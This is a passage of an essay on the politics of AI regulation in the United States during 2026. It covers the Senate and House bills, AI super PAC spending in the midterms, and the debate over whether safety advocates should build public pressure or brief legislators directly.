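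Most of these politicians already had work on AI to build on. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had already approved 11 bills on AI, none of which had reached the House floor. The September warnings seem to have made politicians talk more about AI, but they didn't remove the obstacle to a vote. Senators described a similar situation to Stanciuc (2026), whose article *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* covers three Senate proposals that nobody expected to advance, including Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence.

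Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing before the election and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Polls showed that large majorities supported regulation, but Johnson and Trump evidently did not expect to lose much by ignoring them.

Public pressure has worked better at stopping proposals than at getting laws passed. Leicht thinks 99 senators voted in July 2025 to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. The opponents included musicians in Nashville and followers of Steve Bannon, who only had to agree that they disliked the ban. To pass a law, such a coalition would also have to agree on what should be in it.

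### Quiet politics and the industry's money

Culpepper's work on quiet politics suggests that companies lose influence once voters are watching, which supports the case for seeking public attention. The midterm elections were a rough test of this, because AI had become much more salient by then.

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

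Their spending did not obviously achieve much. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. In October, even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

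This is what Culpepper would predict, but 2026 was also a good year for Democrats. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than which network backed them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Most of that money came from the crypto industry, so the figure is weak evidence about AI.

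Spending on safe seats may also be more useful than it looks. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) describes how crypto super PACs give relatively small sums to candidates who are certain to win, partly to reward their loyalty. If AI companies do the same, they may lose influence over voters but keep their access to legislators, which matters most in quiet politics.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped to write the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan, and he lost. The result doesn't show that voters rejected AI safety, because his supporters outspent his opponents and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on the issue. Other legislators might still take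 the loss as a warning. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, the industry's spending brought the issue publicity that safety advocates have struggled to get through marches.

### Whether angry voters get laws that reduce severe risk

Anger about bills or jobs could easily produce rules that have little effect on advanced models:

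| Complaint | Rule it might lead to | Likely effect on severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills and water use | Limits on building data centres | Small, unless the limits are widespread enough to slow training |
| Lost jobs | Taxes on AI use, retraining, more generous welfare | Very small |
| Harm to children | Age limits on chatbots | Very small |
| Unaccountable companies | Audits, incident reporting, legal liability | Possibly large |
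| AI agents that hack other systems | Compulsory testing, powers to block a model | Large, if the tests work |

The three main bills before Congress in December 2026 deal mostly with unaccountable companies and dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

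The strongest proposal is the draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. People angry about their electricity bills are unlikely to have asked for such a limit, so the idea presumably came from specialists in severe risk.

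Public pressure contributed less to the bills than their timing suggests. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July, nearly seven weeks before Coxon resigned. That version already included independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk.

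Pressure may have had more effect on a later change in how the bills treat state laws. The July version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, whereas none of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Voters' hostility to AI companies could explain it, but so could a change of sponsors. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill, had not formally joined the revised one, so the Democrats who wrote it had less reason to include something Republicans wanted.

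The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts followed both the warnings and the election. But in September, Hawley and Blumenthal cited the danger of AI agents out of control, not jobs or electricity. This weakens the case for leading with everyday harms, because the proposals closest to what safety advocates want came after people had talked openly about severe risk. Wider anger may still have helped by making it safer for politicians to oppose AI companies. The evidence can't show how much each contributed.

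Governments can also act on advanced AI without a new law. Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax, but his officials still prepared for it. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and they describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising what the administration already does.

### What could go wrong if a campaign succeeded

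A partisan split is perhaps the most serious danger, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. *The current AI strategic landscape*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a left-right split as almost inevitable. Liberal and conservative voters had already drifted apart on extinction risk, but not all Republican politicians agreed with Trump. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, though a bill needs far more than one to pass.

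Leicht worries more about badly written law. He expects that once AI is salient, people will blame it for unemployment and other grievances whatever their real cause, so policy will depend more on the state of the economy than on AI's risks. His example is a bill by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose wing of the Democratic Party already opposed powerful corporations. Safety advocates gave both politicians new arguments, which Leicht thinks they used to support an incoherent bill that had no chance of passing.

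He also fears that heavy-handed rules would lead companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well as before release, so at least one bill from a period of high salience addresses this problem. The bill would also let a regulator set standards, which is one way to deal with policies that go out of date. Its greatest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

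Safety advocates could also lose control of their message. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that a broad alliance would "be overwhelmed" by passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and gave disputes over data centres' water use as an example. McCoy replies that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the concerns of people who stay out of politics "will be left out". Extinction already ranks near the bottom of the public's worries about AI, so a coalition could hardly push it much lower. But the coalition could take up time and money that would otherwise go to work on severe risk.

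Officials may also dismiss public concern as the work of wealthy donors. Leicht argues that politicians care about a few thousand protesters mainly as a sign of what many other voters think, and that protesters recruited by a funded campaign are a poor sign of wider opinion. In reply to the comment *Interesting post but I think it can be easily misunderstood*, he explained that he objects to strategically created movements and considers democratic engagement important. Some advocates have told him that votes count no matter who organised the voters, which is true on election day, but legislators have to guess long beforehand how people will vote.

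Leicht would like officials to work on the most delicate policies away from public attention, at least until the next presidential election, and let voters judge the results. He admits that the democratic objection troubles him. Culpepper's work suggests a practical objection, that a lack of public attention also favours the companies. Leicht answers that AI safety has plenty of money and access and doesn't resemble a poor charity fighting the tobacco industry. Public First's spending in New York supports him. But much of that network's strength comes from Anthropic, so a quiet compromise could be partly a deal between AI companies, which de Simone warns against.

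The midterms made it too late to keep AI as a whole out of politics. Leicht had expected this and advises safety advocates to have good proposals ready for politicians who need something to say. McCoy wants organised groups to be there when Congress writes the law, which is compatible with Leicht's advice. They still differ on whether advocates should also make loss of control a popular cause.

### Briefing legislators instead

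ControlAI, a campaign group, has tried to persuade legislators directly. Its approach is based on Alfour's claim, in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour thinks other organisations worry too much about seeming respectable because they assume people have already heard the argument and need persuading.

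*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a team of three in Britain persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly, using warnings of extinction. A message that does badly with the public can therefore do well with legislators who have time to hear it explained. The result also counts against PauseAI's account of politicians who believe a briefing and then do nothing.

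However, parliamentarians risk little by signing a public statement, and the two Houses of Parliament have well over a thousand members. Votes to regulate AI against their own party's leaders would be stronger evidence. The legislators who signed were presumably also the easiest to convince.

Policies won without public attention can be easy to undo. Transformer credits insiders with helping to bring about Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Safety Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. When Trump rescinded the order, few voters probably noticed. A public campaign might have made that more politically damaging for him, though voters seldom punish a president over a technical order.

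No study has compared briefings with public pressure. A campaign group could compare them by briefing a hundred legislators and asking supporters in a randomly chosen half of the districts to write to their legislators as well. If only the legislators who received letters then sponsored or voted for bills, PauseAI would have good evidence that private persuasion is not enough. If both groups acted alike, ControlAI could reasonably rely on briefings without involving the public.

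Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes the British campaign against slavery as a model because it combined lobbying in Parliament with popular support. Its organisers founded their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous within a few years would need the same combination to work much faster.
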